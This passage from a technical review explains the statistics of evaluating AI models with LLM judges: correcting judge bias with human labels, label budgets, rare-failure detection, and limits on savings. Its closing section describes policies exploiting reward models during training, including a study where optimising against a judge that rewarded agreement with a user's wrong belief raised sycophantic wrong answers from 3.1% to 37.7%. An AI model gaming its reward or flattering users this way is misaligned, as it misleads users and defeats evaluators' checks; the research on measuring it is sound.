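When *N* is very large, this is 0.133 / 0.21, the same 0.635. The variance then becomes Var(*h*)(1 − ρ²)/*n*, where ρ is the correlation between the human labels and the judge's grades. Here ρ is 0.62 and the margin is 5.1 points.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin with 200 random labels |
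|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 66.7% | ±6.5 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 66.7% | ±8.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, plain | 66.7% | ±5.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, optimal weight | 66.7% | ±5.1 points |

The sensitivity-specificity correction does worse here than ignoring the judge. It uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and ignores the share of labelled outputs that people passed, which in a random sample is already an unbiased estimate of the true pass rate. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that in large random samples even plain prediction-powered inference has lower variance than this correction for any judge that is better than chance but imperfect. Lee and colleagues calculated that, if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%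 for their correction to beat human labels alone, and higher still if the true rate is far from one half. None of the seven judges they assessed using votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was on the AlpacaEval benchmark.

Chen and colleagues compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. They treated a random 10% of the votes as the labelled set, around 41 to 49 per pair of models, and repeated the exercise 1,000 times with two judges. The 90% intervals for the win rate were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with the optimal weight, 35 to 44 with the plain correction and 76 to 96 with sensitivity and specificity. The labelled votes alone would give an interval of about 23 to 26 points, so using these judges, whose values of *J* were between 0.14 and 0.46, did not narrow the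 interval. The uncorrected scores were worse still, and for several pairings their intervals never contained the true win rate.

### Choosing outputs by type, and changes in the mix

The sensitivity-specificity correction depends on two separate estimates, and a developer can sometimes choose how many labels to spend on each. If the labelled set has *m₁* good outputs and *m₀* bad ones, and the judge has graded a very large number of others, the variance is approximately

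$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{(1-b)^2\,q(1-q)}{m_0} + \frac{b^2\,p(1-p)}{m_1}\right]$$

Lee and colleagues start with a pilot of about ten outputs of each type to get rough error rates, then choose the rest so that

$$m_0 \approx \left(\frac{1}{a} - 1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{1-p}}\; m_1$$

The rule assigns more labels to bad outputs when the judge is worse at recognising them or when it passes few outputs overall. In the example, the judge's error rate is three times as high on bad outputs as on good ones, and the rule gives 0.74 bad outputs for every good one, or about 85 bad and 115 good. A random sample would contain about 67 bad and 133 good, so using the rule reduces the margin only from 8.3 to 8.1 points.

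The rule also assumes that the developer can select outputs by type, but an output's type is unknown until someone labels it. In this batch, a developer would have to label about 255 random outputs to find 85 bad ones, and would do better to use all 255 labels. The rule is more useful when bad outputs are available from another source, such as an existing set of answers with known errors.

The sensitivity-specificity correction has an advantage when the labelled outputs come from elsewhere and so contain a different proportion of good ones. Suppose the labelled set is half good and half bad, while the batch is still two-thirds good. On the labelled set, false passes make up 15% of outputs and false fails 5%, so prediction-powered inference subtracts 10 points from the judge's 70% and estimates 60%. The judge's sensitivity and specificity are still 0.90 and 0.70, so the sensitivity-specificity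 correction still gives the correct 66.7%. Lee and colleagues ran simulations that held the true rate at 50% and varied the labelled set's rate from 25% to 75%, and found that only the sensitivity-specificity correction stayed unbiased.

A developer who knows how the mix changed can avoid the problem by weighting each group by its share of all outputs, as with any stratified sample. With labels on 100 outputs that the judge passed and 100 that it failed, the estimated share of good outputs is 0.7 × 85.7% + 0.3 × 22.2%, which is again 66.7%.

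Lee and colleagues' result depends on the assumption that the judge's chance of passing an output depends only on whether the output is good, so that sensitivity and specificity are the same in the labelled set and the batch. The assumption may fail if the bad outputs in the labelled set contain crude mistakes and those in the batch contain subtle ones. Lee and colleagues mention that the judge's behaviour could also depend on features such as length, and suggest extending the method to allow for this.

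### Sharing one calibration between models

If a judge's error rates depend only on whether an output is good, a developer can measure them once and reuse them for every model. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), which discusses testing a changed AI system against the old one, explains that when the judge has the same error rates on both systems, the difference between their measured pass rates is the true difference multiplied by *J*. Here *J* is the share of good outputs the judge passes minus the share of bad outputs it passes. If *J* is 0.6, a true gain of 5 points shows up as 3 points, which is too small but has the right sign.

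Unequal accuracy across models is much more damaging. Suppose the 66.7% in the example belongs to model A, and model B has a true rate of 80%. Model B's good answers are longer, and the judge passes only 80% of them. The judge's specificity is still 0.70, so it passes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 70%, of B's outputs, the same as for A. If the developer reuses A's error rates, both models get a corrected score of 66.7%. For B, that is 13 points too low, while the uncorrected score was 10 points too low.

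Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derived the general formula. If *p* and *q* are the shared error rates and *p′* and *q′* are the judge's actual rates on the new model, the corrected score has a bias of

$$\frac{b\,(p'-p) + (1-b)(q-q')}{p+q-1}$$

The denominator is again *J*, so the same mismatch causes a larger error when the judge is weaker. A developer who has labels from model B can avoid this problem by using prediction-powered inference. Of B's outputs, 6% are false passes and 16% are false fails, so the correction adds 10 points to the judge's 70% and gives the true pass rate of 80%.

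Prediction-powered inference has the same problem if it uses human labels of another model's outputs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that it would then need a weight of 1/*J* to be unbiased, which turns it into the sensitivity-specificity correction. In the example, the weight would rise from 0.635 to 1.67. As the judge gets worse, this weight grows without limit, whereas the optimal weight with labels of the model's own outputs shrinks towards zero, so the estimate relies more on the human labels.

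Fiedler tested this by simulating two models with a true gap of 5 points. *J* was 0.3 for one model and ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 for the other. The bias of the shared correction grew with the difference in *J*. At the largest difference, the shared correction was further from the true gap than the raw scores were, and its intervals contained the true gap less often. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model remained comparatively stable.

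Results on real answers were more mixed. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, using Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B as judges. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate in biology. The judges could barely distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, with *J* at 0.09 and 0.18, but did better on Qwen's answers, at 0.38 and 0.53. The raw scores put Gemma 3 behind by 12.7 and 11.5 points. The shared correction widened the gap to 33.0 and 21.8 points, with intervals that excluded zero, so a researcher using it would have been confident of the wrong conclusion.

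Sensitivity and specificity measured separately for each model gave intervals about 100 points wide. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but by about 13 to 15 points, when the true lead was 4.8 points. In three of four versions, the interval did not include the true lead. One possible reason is that with a weak judge the estimate depends almost entirely on the human-labelled questions, and Gemma 3 may have had a larger lead on those than on the test questions.

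Comparing *J* for the two models gave a clear warning in biology but not in mathematics, where the intervals for the difference in *J* included zero. The models' true accuracies in mathematics were only 0.3 points apart, yet the shared correction put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 and 5.7 points, again with intervals that excluded zero. Fiedler therefore treats a small measured difference in *J* as necessary but not sufficient for sharing labels.

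A judge that agrees closely with people can still produce false positives. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated comparisons with no true difference and ran standard tests on the judge's raw scores. For ratings on a five-point scale, false positives were most common when weighted kappa was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call almost perfect agreement. They returned to the expected rate only above 0.99. This is probably because a consistent judge produces little random noise, so even a small bias towards one group looks statistically significant. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) recommends validating a judge on the specific comparison a study will report, because epidemiologists have long known that errors that differ between groups can inflate or reverse a result.

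### Agents and long transcripts

A judge's error rates can differ between models even if it doesn't know which model it is grading, because models produce different kinds of output. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, a set of expert labels for AI agents' work on websites. Three judges had sensitivities between 0.84 and 0.88 on the shortest third of the transcripts but between 0.18 and 0.48 on the longest third, so they marked most of the successful long attempts as failures. The data do not show that length itself was the cause, but a correction based on average sensitivity would be unfair to an agent that tends to produce long transcripts.

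Ameur and colleagues then built a partly simulated test with four agents. Even when they gave the shared correction the exact average error rates, its estimates were wrong by up to 24.5 points, and it never ranked the agents correctly in 250 runs. Its 95% intervals contained the true rate less than 2% of the time. Randomly auditing each agent's work reduced the largest bias to under 0.3 points.

The audit method generalises prediction-powered inference. A statistical model predicts the human label for every transcript from its features and the judge's verdict. People then label a random selection, and each audited transcript adds a correction equal to the human label minus the prediction, divided by the transcript's chance of being selected. If that chance is one in ten, the difference counts ten times because the transcript also represents nine others like it. The estimate is unbiased even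 if the predictions are poor, provided the evaluator knows the selection chances. The evaluator can therefore audit more heavily where the human label is hardest to predict.

Another option is to measure the judge's error rates separately for each kind of transcript. Ameur and colleagues tried this with 48 combinations of length, task type and tool use, requiring at least five good and five bad labelled examples in each. With 600 labels, they had enough examples to cover only 21% of the target transcripts, and with 4,800 labels they covered 80%. The average error fell from 18.8 to 7.7 points, while auditing a random 12% of the transcripts kept it at about 2 points.

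Running the same judge several times and taking a majority vote doesn't reliably help. If the judge is right 40% of the time on some kind of transcript, a majority of three independent runs is right only 35% of the time. The judge's errors also change when a policy learns to exploit it, so old calibration labels can become misleading during training.

### Very small labelled sets

The margins for the 200-label example were calculated as if the judge's error rates and the best weight were known. In practice, the developer estimates them from the same labels. A sample of 20 from the example would contain about seven bad outputs. If the judge failed four of them, its estimated specificity would be 0.57 and the corrected score about 58%. If it failed six, the specificity would be 0.86 and the score about 74%, a difference of 16 points from just two verdicts.

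Prediction-powered inference is steadier, but the weight becomes unreliable. *PPI++* reported that the weighted version was essentially never worse than human labels alone in its simulations, and the theory supports this for large samples. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculated what happens in small ones. If the labels and scores follow a bell curve and the supply of unlabelled outputs is unlimited, the judge helps only if

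$$|\rho| > \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-2}}$$

With 20 labels, the judge's scores improve the estimate only if their correlation with the human labels is above 0.24. The judge in the running example has a correlation of 0.62, well above that threshold. Scores with no correlation make the estimate worse, because chance patterns in the labels give them some weight when they should have none.

Real data can require more labels. In a protein dataset where the correlation was 0.81, Mani and colleagues found that the weighted method needed at least 10 labels to improve on the labels alone. Its intervals were also too narrow. With 20 labels, they contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than intervals from the labels alone. The usual formula chooses the weight that makes the estimate look most precise, then measures precision on the same labels, so the method always appears to improve on the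 labels alone.

Cross-fitting avoids this by splitting the labels in half. The developer estimates a weight from each half, applies it to the other half and averages the two results. This removes the bias and gives more reliable intervals, but each weight depends on half as many labels. With 20 labels, the required correlation rises from 0.24 to 0.35.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) is more encouraging. In its simulations with normally distributed data, tests using an estimated weight detected real effects nearly as often as tests using the ideal weight, even with 20 labels. This is consistent with Mani and colleagues, since intervals that are too narrow also make effects easier to detect.

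Arawjo's software, evalstats, does not report corrected results with fewer than 15 human labels or 50 judge-scored items, and it pulls the estimated weight towards a more stable value when there are few labels. In several million simulated trials with no true effect, its nine corrected tests kept false positives close to the expected 5%, as long as people labelled a random selection. The tests did worse when the chance of being labelled depended on the outputs, so developers who label whatever is convenient may get a correction that looks precise but is wrong.

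Developers often check the confidence interval as labels arrive and stop when it seems decisive, which is another source of false confidence. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits of up to 3,000 outputs each, recalculating an ordinary 95% interval after each output. In only 53.5% of the audits, every interval contained the true rate. Confidence sequences, which are designed for continuous checking, achieved 99.5% but gave wider intervals.

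### When a bias can be removed at all

Both corrections need human labels. It would be cheaper to find a judge's bias from its own verdicts. If a judge prefers long answers, for example, a developer could add length to the Bradley–Terry model and estimate how much it matters:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-[(\theta_A-\theta_B) + c\,(x_A-x_B)]}}$$

Suppose a judge's verdicts depend only on each answer's apparent quality, θ + *cx*, where θ is the answer's quality, *x* is its length and *c* is the judge's bias towards length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves that no number of comparisons can then separate the bias from quality.

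Suppose a short answer has a quality of 2.0 and a long one has a quality of 1.0, and the judge adds 1.5 for length. The long answer then has an apparent quality of 2.5, so the judge prefers it 62% of the time. An unbiased judge would do the same if the long answer's quality really were 2.5. The bias is therefore not identifiable, meaning that different values of it predict the same data.

Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of verdicts from real judges. They fixed the bias at various values and let the estimated qualities adjust. Every version fitted the verdicts equally well to four decimal places, and having 26 times as many comparisons made no difference. However, a developer can measure bias towards whichever answer comes first by showing the judge the same two answers in both orders.

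Software will still produce an estimate of the length bias, but it has to add an assumption to choose between the equally good fits. The usual assumption is that quality and length are unrelated, so the software treats any association between length and the judge's preferences as bias. If longer answers really are better, the correction also removes some of the score they earned for quality.

This happened on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human quality scores. Longer summaries tended to get higher human scores. Xu and colleagues measured the share of the truly best summaries that appeared at the top of the ranking. Correcting for length reduced this share from 52% to 43%, averaged over 20 articles. On Nectar, where GPT-4 had ranked seven answers to each prompt, it fell from 58% to 52%.

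The same kind of correction worked well on LLMBar, a benchmark that includes bad answers written to look attractive. In one of its adversarial subsets, GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer answer 40% of the time, but the longer answer was better only 13% of the time. Correcting for length and formatting raised agreement with the right verdict from 58% to 86%. Xu and colleagues fitted this correction using the benchmark's human labels, which supplied information missing from the judge's verdicts. Human labels can't do this if the labellers share the judge's bias toward longer answers, because the bias then doesn't show up in the difference between human and judge scores.

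Developers can also estimate a judge's length bias by writing the same content in a short and a long version. If the extra words add nothing of value, the two versions are equal in quality, so any preference between them must come from length or order. With 40 pieces of content in two versions each, Xu and colleagues could estimate the bias from the judge's verdicts alone. This method requires control over how the answers are written.

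Where that is impossible, Xu and colleagues suggest correcting for length only if the corrected ranking agrees with a few trusted labels at least as well as the original ranking does. They tested this rule on 60 sets of items with five judges. With ten or more trusted labels, it never applied the correction where length reflected real quality, although with so small a sample the true failure rate could be as high as 6%. The rule was also cautious where length was irrelevant to quality, leaving the correction off in about two-thirds of those sets with ten labels and in 41% with 40.

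## How many human labels are needed and how many a judge can save

Before collecting any labels, a developer can work out how many a given precision requires. If people label randomly chosen outputs, the pass rate is *b* and the acceptable 95% margin of error is *m*, the number is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, b(1-b)}{m^2}$$

At a pass rate of 50%, which requires the most labels, a margin of 5 points takes about 385 labels and a margin of 1 point takes about 9,600. Halving the margin quadruples the number of labels needed. The size of the batch hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 385 labels give almost the same margin for a million outputs as for 20,000.

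Comparing two models takes more labels than evaluating one, because both estimates contain error. A developer needs about 770 labels for each model to measure the difference between two pass rates near 50% to within 5 points, if the two samples are independent. Labelling both models' answers to the same questions usually reduces the number needed, because a sample with unusually many hard questions lowers both scores.

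### Rare faults

Small sets of human labels work for estimating average quality because every label adds information about the average. Finding a fault that occurs once in a thousand outputs takes many more labels, since nearly all of them only confirm that one more output doesn't have the fault.

If people check 300 random outputs and find no serious failures, the true failure rate could still be about 1%, because at that rate a sample of 300 has a 5% chance of containing none. The 95% upper limit after *n* clean outputs is about 3/*n*, so ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 labels without a failure. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a service answering a million requests a day would produce 100 failures a day, yet a check of 300 outputs would have a 97% chance of finding none. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns for this reason that behaviour nobody saw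 during development is likely to become prominent once a model is in wide use.

A judge helps people find rare failures, but it helps much less in showing that few remain. Suppose a judge flags 10,000 of a million outputs. People check 300 of the flagged outputs and find 27 failures, which suggests about 900 among all the flagged outputs. They also check 300 unflagged outputs and find none. The failure rate among the unflagged outputs could still be 1%, which would mean almost 10,000 more failures.

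### What a judge's scores are worth in labels

For average quality, a judge's contribution is easier to state. With the optimal weight and a very large supply of judge scores, prediction-powered inference has 1 − ρ² times the variance of human labels alone, where ρ is again the correlation between the human labels and the judge's grades. Adding the judge is therefore equivalent to multiplying the number of labels by

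$$\tau = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

Dorner and colleagues call this the sample efficiency factor. The share of labels saved equals the squared correlation, ρ², so a judge with ρ² = 0.5 saves half of them.

In the 200-label example, the judge agrees with people on 83% of outputs and the squared correlation is 0.38. The factor is about 1.6, so the judge is worth about 120 extra labels. That assumes an almost unlimited number of judged outputs. With a finite number, *N*, that includes the labelled ones, Arawjo gives the effective number of labels as

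$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1-\rho^2\,(1-n/N)}$$

With 1,000 judged outputs, the 200 labels are worth about 288, and the judge's contribution falls from about 120 labels to 88.

The agreement rate is a poor guide to these savings. For pass-or-fail grades, the squared correlation is

$$\rho^2 = J^2\,\frac{b(1-b)}{a(1-a)}$$

where *a* is again the judge's pass rate and *J* is Youden's *J*. Suppose the judge in the example keeps the same sensitivity and specificity but grades a model whose outputs are 95% good. Its agreement with people rises from 83% to 89%, while its squared correlation falls to 0.15 and the factor to 1.18. In the extreme case, a judge that passes a random 95% of this model's outputs agrees with people 90.5% of the time and has no bias at all, but it saves nothing. The developer doesn't know that the bias is zero, and measuring it takes as many labels as measuring the pass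 rate directly.

In Arawjo's simulations with 1,000 judged items, statistical tests worked as well as they would have with about 1.5 times as many labels when the squared correlation was 0.4, and about 2.3 times as many when it was 0.6. At 0.2, the average gain in the worst setting was only 6%. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each model or other condition, and a squared correlation of at least 0.4. The judge in the running example is just below that correlation threshold.

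### Why a weaker judge cannot save more than half

Judges are most attractive for evaluating a new model that may be better than any existing one. Dorner and colleagues proved that this is also where they save least. Their theorem applies when human labels and judge grades are both pass-or-fail, people label a random sample, and the judge agrees with people at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds:

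$$0.5 \le r \le b$$

Here *r* is the agreement rate and *b* is the model's true pass rate. Under these conditions, the squared correlation is at most 0.5 and the factor is at most 2, however many outputs the judge grades. Dorner and colleagues also proved that no unbiased method that uses only the verdicts, and not the content of the prompts, has a lower variance than optimally weighted prediction-powered inference.

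To see where the limit comes from, suppose 10% of a model's outputs are bad and the judge is wrong about 10% of all outputs. The judge's grades are most informative if it catches every bad output and makes all its errors by failing good ones. It then fails 20% of the outputs, and half of those are good. The squared correlation is 0.44 and the factor is 1.8. If the model succeeds 99% of the time and the judge agrees with people 99% of the time, the same pattern of errors still makes half the failing grades wrong, and the factor is 1.98.

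The proof covers all the other ways of dividing the errors. For a fixed pass rate and agreement rate, the judge's specificity determines how its errors divide between false passes and false fails. Dorner and colleagues differentiated the squared correlation with respect to specificity and found that it is always highest at one end of the specificity range. If specificity is 0, so that the judge passes every bad output, the squared correlation never exceeds 1/9. If specificity is 1, it can approach 0.5, but only as the pass rate and the agreement rate both approach 100%.

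A judge that gives a probability instead of a simple pass or fail usually supplies more information. The limit survives in a somewhat weaker form, which has a short proof. Suppose the probabilities are calibrated, so that outputs with a score of *s* are good a share *s* of the time. The average squared error at that score is *s*(1 − *s*). The "soft" disagreement, meaning the average probability the judge gave to the wrong verdict, is 2*s*(1 − *s*), exactly twice as much. If *D* is the soft disagreement over all outputs, then

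$$\rho^2 = 1-\frac{D}{2b(1-b)}$$

When the judge is no more accurate than the model, *D* is at least 1 − *b*, so the squared correlation is at most 1 − 1/(2*b*), which is never more than 0.5. Recalibrating a judge's scores never lowers their squared correlation with human labels, so the limit also holds for uncalibrated scores whose recalibrated versions meet the condition. The result is weaker because it applies only to prediction-powered inference, not to every unbiased method.

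Better judges have a higher ceiling. If a judge's error rate is a fraction ε of the model's, it can reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of at most 2/ε. In the running example, the judge is wrong on 16.7% of outputs and the model fails on 33.3%, so ε is one half and the ceiling is 4. The actual factor is 1.6, so an ordinary judge can fall well below the ceiling.

### Tests on benchmarks

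Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible factor for real models on three benchmarks. On MMLU, they used one model's answers as the answer key for another. The factor was often well below 2, and it reached 2 only when leading models of the time graded the much weaker Llama-2-7B. It stayed below 2 even when GPT-4 graded the weaker Llama-3-70B. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, no pairing reached 2, even when the strongest model graded the weakest.

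MT-Bench is closer to the open-ended tasks that developers want judges for. Experts compared answers from six models, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs. The factor came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. The theorem alone probably did not guarantee that it would stay below 2, because win rates average about 50% and most were likely below the judge's agreement rate. The formula for ρ² may explain why the factor came so close to 2. If a model wins half its comparisons and the judge agrees with experts 85% of the time, with evenly split errors, the squared correlation is 0.49 and the factor is 1.96.

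On MMLU, Dorner and colleagues used the probability that Llama-3.1-405B gave to each evaluated model's answer. This consistently raised the factor, but only to slightly above 2 for Llama-3-70B, and it remained below 2 for Claude 3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5.

The savings can be much smaller if the model is right wherever the judge is right. For model A in the earlier test of 100 yes-or-no questions, the factor is 1.009, so 1,000 human labels with the judge's help are worth 1,009 without it. The factor is at most 1.125 for any judge and model related in this way on yes-or-no questions.

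These models date from 2024 or earlier, and today's judges are far more accurate. But the theorem depends on the judge's accuracy relative to the evaluated model's, so the limit remains when both improve. Larger savings are possible when a strong model grades a much weaker one, or when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. Dorner and colleagues also mention tasks with enough data to train a specialised evaluator. A developer has none of these advantages when evaluating the newest model on work that is as hard to judge as to do.

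### Planning a two-stage study

A developer can include the judge when planning how many labels to collect. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes a two-stage design borrowed from statistical work on missing data. In the first stage, the judge grades all *N* outputs. In the second, people grade a random *n* of them, and an estimator of the same kind as prediction-powered inference combines the two sets of grades. If *n*\* is the number of labels the study would need without a judge, Kim's formula can be rearranged to give

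$$n = \frac{N}{1+\dfrac{N/n^*-1}{1-\rho^2}}$$

Suppose a study would need 200 human labels without a judge (*n*\*), the judge grades 2,000 outputs (*N*), and the squared correlation between the judge's grades and human labels (ρ²) is 0.70. *N*/*n*\* is then 10, so people need to label 2,000/(1 + 9/0.30) outputs, which rounds up to 65. If the judge graded only 400 outputs, they would need to label 93. However many outputs the judge grades, people must label at least *n*\*(1 − ρ²), which is 60 here.

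ρ² must be estimated from an earlier study or a pilot, and a small pilot gives an imprecise estimate. If a pilot with 30 labels measures a squared correlation of 0.70, and the data roughly follow a bell curve, the 95% interval runs from about 0.47 to 0.85. If the true value is 0.47, the planned 65 labels would have the precision of about 119 labels instead of 200. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low value. Using 0.47 would raise the requirement from 65 labels to about 111.

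Many combinations of *n* and *N* give the same precision, so the developer also has to choose the cheapest. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, worked out the best share of judged outputs for people to label when that share is the same throughout:

$$\pi = \sqrt{\frac{c_j}{c_h}\cdot\frac{E[(h-j)^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(h)-E[(h-j)^2]}}$$

Here *c_j* and *c_h* are the costs of a judge's grade and a human label, and *E*[(*h* − *j*)²] is the judge's average squared error. In the running example, the squared error is 0.167 and the variance of the human labels is 0.222, so the second fraction is 3. Under this rule, people should label about 5.5% of the outputs if a human label costs 1,000 times as much as a judge's grade, and about 17% if it costs 100 times as much. When the judge's squared error is as large as the variance of the human labels,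 people should label everything.

### Choosing which outputs people label

Judge scores can also help decide which outputs people label. The simplest method, stratified sampling, is to group outputs with similar scores and have people label the same fraction of each group. The scores affect only which outputs people see, so no statistical correction is necessary.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, using three collections of human preferences, two judges and labels for a quarter of the items. Sorting the items into ten groups by score reduced the mean squared error by between 7% and 38% compared with sampling that ignored the scores. Also using the judge's scores to correct the estimate added almost nothing. Even the best possible linear correction, which a developer could not know in advance, reduced the error by only a further 1% to 3.5%.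 The savings from sampling and correction overlap because both use the same information.

Ten score groups can be too many when there are few labels. In one dataset with four kinds of task and 100 labels, using ten score groups per task created 40 groups, 30 of which received only two labels each. Using five groups per task gave a lower error.

A more ambitious approach is to collect more labels in groups where human verdicts vary most. A few labels are enough for a group in which people pass every output, but a group that is half good and half bad needs more. The classical rule, Neyman allocation, makes the number of labels in each group proportional to the group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its human labels. That standard deviation is unknown before people label anything, so Liu and colleagues estimated it from the judge's confidence.

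The method was tested on 19 question-answering systems, where people had marked whether each answer was supported by the evidence it cited. Compared with proportional sampling, it lowered the mean squared error for 13 systems and raised it for 6, with changes from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. For the system with the largest reduction, people had given every output in the five lowest-scoring groups the same label, so taking labels from those groups lost no accuracy. For the system with the largest increase, the judge's scores indicated near-certainty about the highest-scoring group, and the method cut that group's labels from 25 to 5, but people had approved only 77% of its answers. An overconfident judge can therefore cause the method to collect too few labels where the judge makes mistakes.

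One remedy is to estimate the variation from a pilot round of human labels. Liu and colleagues found that a cautious version of this, which stayed close to the score-based allocation, reduced the error for 17 of the 19 systems. But its nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 88% to 94% of the time, and on the preference data it helped in one of eight cases.

Angelopoulos and colleagues studied a related method that decides separately for each output whether a human should label it, with a higher chance when the judge seems unsure. On Chatbot Arena comparisons, it reached a given error with about 40% of the budget needed to label everything. However, the expensive "strong rater" in that test was a panel of verdicts from Gemini 1.5 Flash, so the result is weak evidence about human labelling. On a question-answering dataset with human labels, favouring uncertain outputs was only slightly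 better than choosing at random.

Kim's calculations also suggest that dividing labels carefully between groups of outputs saves only a modest number of them. In one example, a judge's squared correlation with people is 0.8 on half the outputs and 0.3 on the other half, and the goal is to match the precision of 200 labels. The best allocation needs 94 labels, 33 from the half where the judge is better and 61 from the other. Kim compares this with a design that needs 195, but that design takes most of its labels from the half where they are least useful. Sampling both halves at the same rate would need about 101. Across the cases Kim examined, the largest saving over uniform sampling was 12.9%.

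Sometimes the aim is to measure the judge's reliability instead of a model's pass rate. In *Metric Match* (2026), Unell, Boneh and colleagues drew 20 random candidate sets of outputs and calculated how well the judge agreed with other language models on each. People then labelled the set whose agreement was closest to that of the whole collection. On average, this method needed 32.5% fewer labels than random selection for the same accuracy, but it beat random selection in only 53.8% of individual trials. The chosen outputs are also not a simple random sample, so a developer can't assume that the corrections for judge bias remain valid on them.

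### What the labels cost

The cost of a calibration set depends mostly on how long an expert needs to grade each item. At GDPval's 109 minutes and $86 per grading, 385 labels would take about 700 hours and cost about $33,000, and the 9,600 labels needed for a margin of 1 point would cost about $826,000. A judge that reached the factor-of-two limit would reduce that last figure to about $413,000.

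Medical specialists can cost far more. Unell and colleagues cite a rate of up to $500 an hour for oncologists, and note that some labelling tasks take several hours. Their cost estimate assumes that each label takes five minutes, which comes to about $42. On one medical dataset, their selection method needed 25 labels where random selection needed 50, saving $1,042. If each label took two hours at the same rate, 385 labels would cost $385,000.

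One set of labels rarely serves every purpose. Tuning a judge and correcting its scores require separate labels, and Arawjo counts even informal prompt changes as tuning. Agreement can also vary greatly within one subject. In a study of empathic communication cited by Kim, the weighted kappa between experts and language models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of the conversations, so good agreement on one aspect would have been a poor reason to trust the judge on another.

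Evaluating new models requires more human labels because a judge's bias can differ from one model to the next. Suppose a developer wants to evaluate four models in each of five medical specialties, with 100 human labels per combination. The 2,000 labels would cost $172,000 at GDPval's rate, and each estimate near 50% would have a margin of error of almost 10 points. The best judge allowed by the factor-of-two theorem would reduce that margin to about 7 points. Training a model against the judge changes the model's outputs, which requires still more labels.

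Labels on older models' answers remain useful for planning. Angelopoulos and colleagues used comparisons between other models to decide how often to consult the expensive rater about GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, then collected new labels on those two models' answers. If the older comparisons are a poor guide, the developer spends the budget less efficiently, but the estimate remains unbiased because the labels used to correct it are on answers from the models being evaluated.

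## What happens when a policy is trained against the reward model

A calibration set built before training can only contain outputs from the untrained policy or from other models. Training then makes highly scored outputs more likely, including those the reward model overrates. The overrated outputs may have been so rare at the start that nobody labelled one.

A common idealisation of training multiplies the probability of each output by a factor that grows exponentially with its score:

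$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{k\,r(y)}$$

Here *r* is the score, and *k* increases with how strongly training optimizes for it. Suppose a reward model gives every good answer the same score but scores one kind of flawed answer a point higher. Suppose also that the untrained policy writes that kind once in 1,000 outputs. With *k* at 7, training multiplies the odds of the flawed answer by about 1,100, so it makes up 52% of the new policy's outputs. A calibration set of 200 random outputs from the untrained policy would have an 82% chance of containing none of these flawed answers, and the reward model would then look perfect.

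In *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues calculated the effect for a real model answering trivia questions. The user first said they believed a wrong answer, and a judge rewarded agreement with the user. The untrained model gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time, and optimising against the judge raised this to 37.7%. They then tried to repair the judge before optimisation by replacing its score with the true one on each labelled answer. With 256 labels on answers drawn from the untrained model, the error rate after optimisation was still above 33%, because 97% of the labels fell on correct answers. When they drew the 256 answers so that about half were wrong, the error rate fell to 2.1%.

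Reward models also learn such faults by accident. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Because apologies earned high scores, the policy kept producing them until training collapsed.

Some reward models stay accurate during training. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the average reward remained 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy throughout a 100-step run. The researchers could measure this gap because they had an answer key for all 25,600 answers. On an unverifiable task, they would have needed people to label new outputs during the run.

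### Over-optimisation

OpenAI's early summarisation work had already found that too much training against a reward model made summaries worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised policies against the smaller models. The gold score rose at first, peaked and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. Training past that peak is called over-optimisation.

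The researchers also studied best-of-*n* sampling, in which a policy writes *n* answers and the reward model picks one. There, the gain in the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The constant α sets the early gains and β the later losses. The gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Larger reward models and more training comparisons gave better gold scores.

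Collecting more comparisons before training raises the peak slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a limit for a simplified model in which the true quality of answers follows a bell curve:

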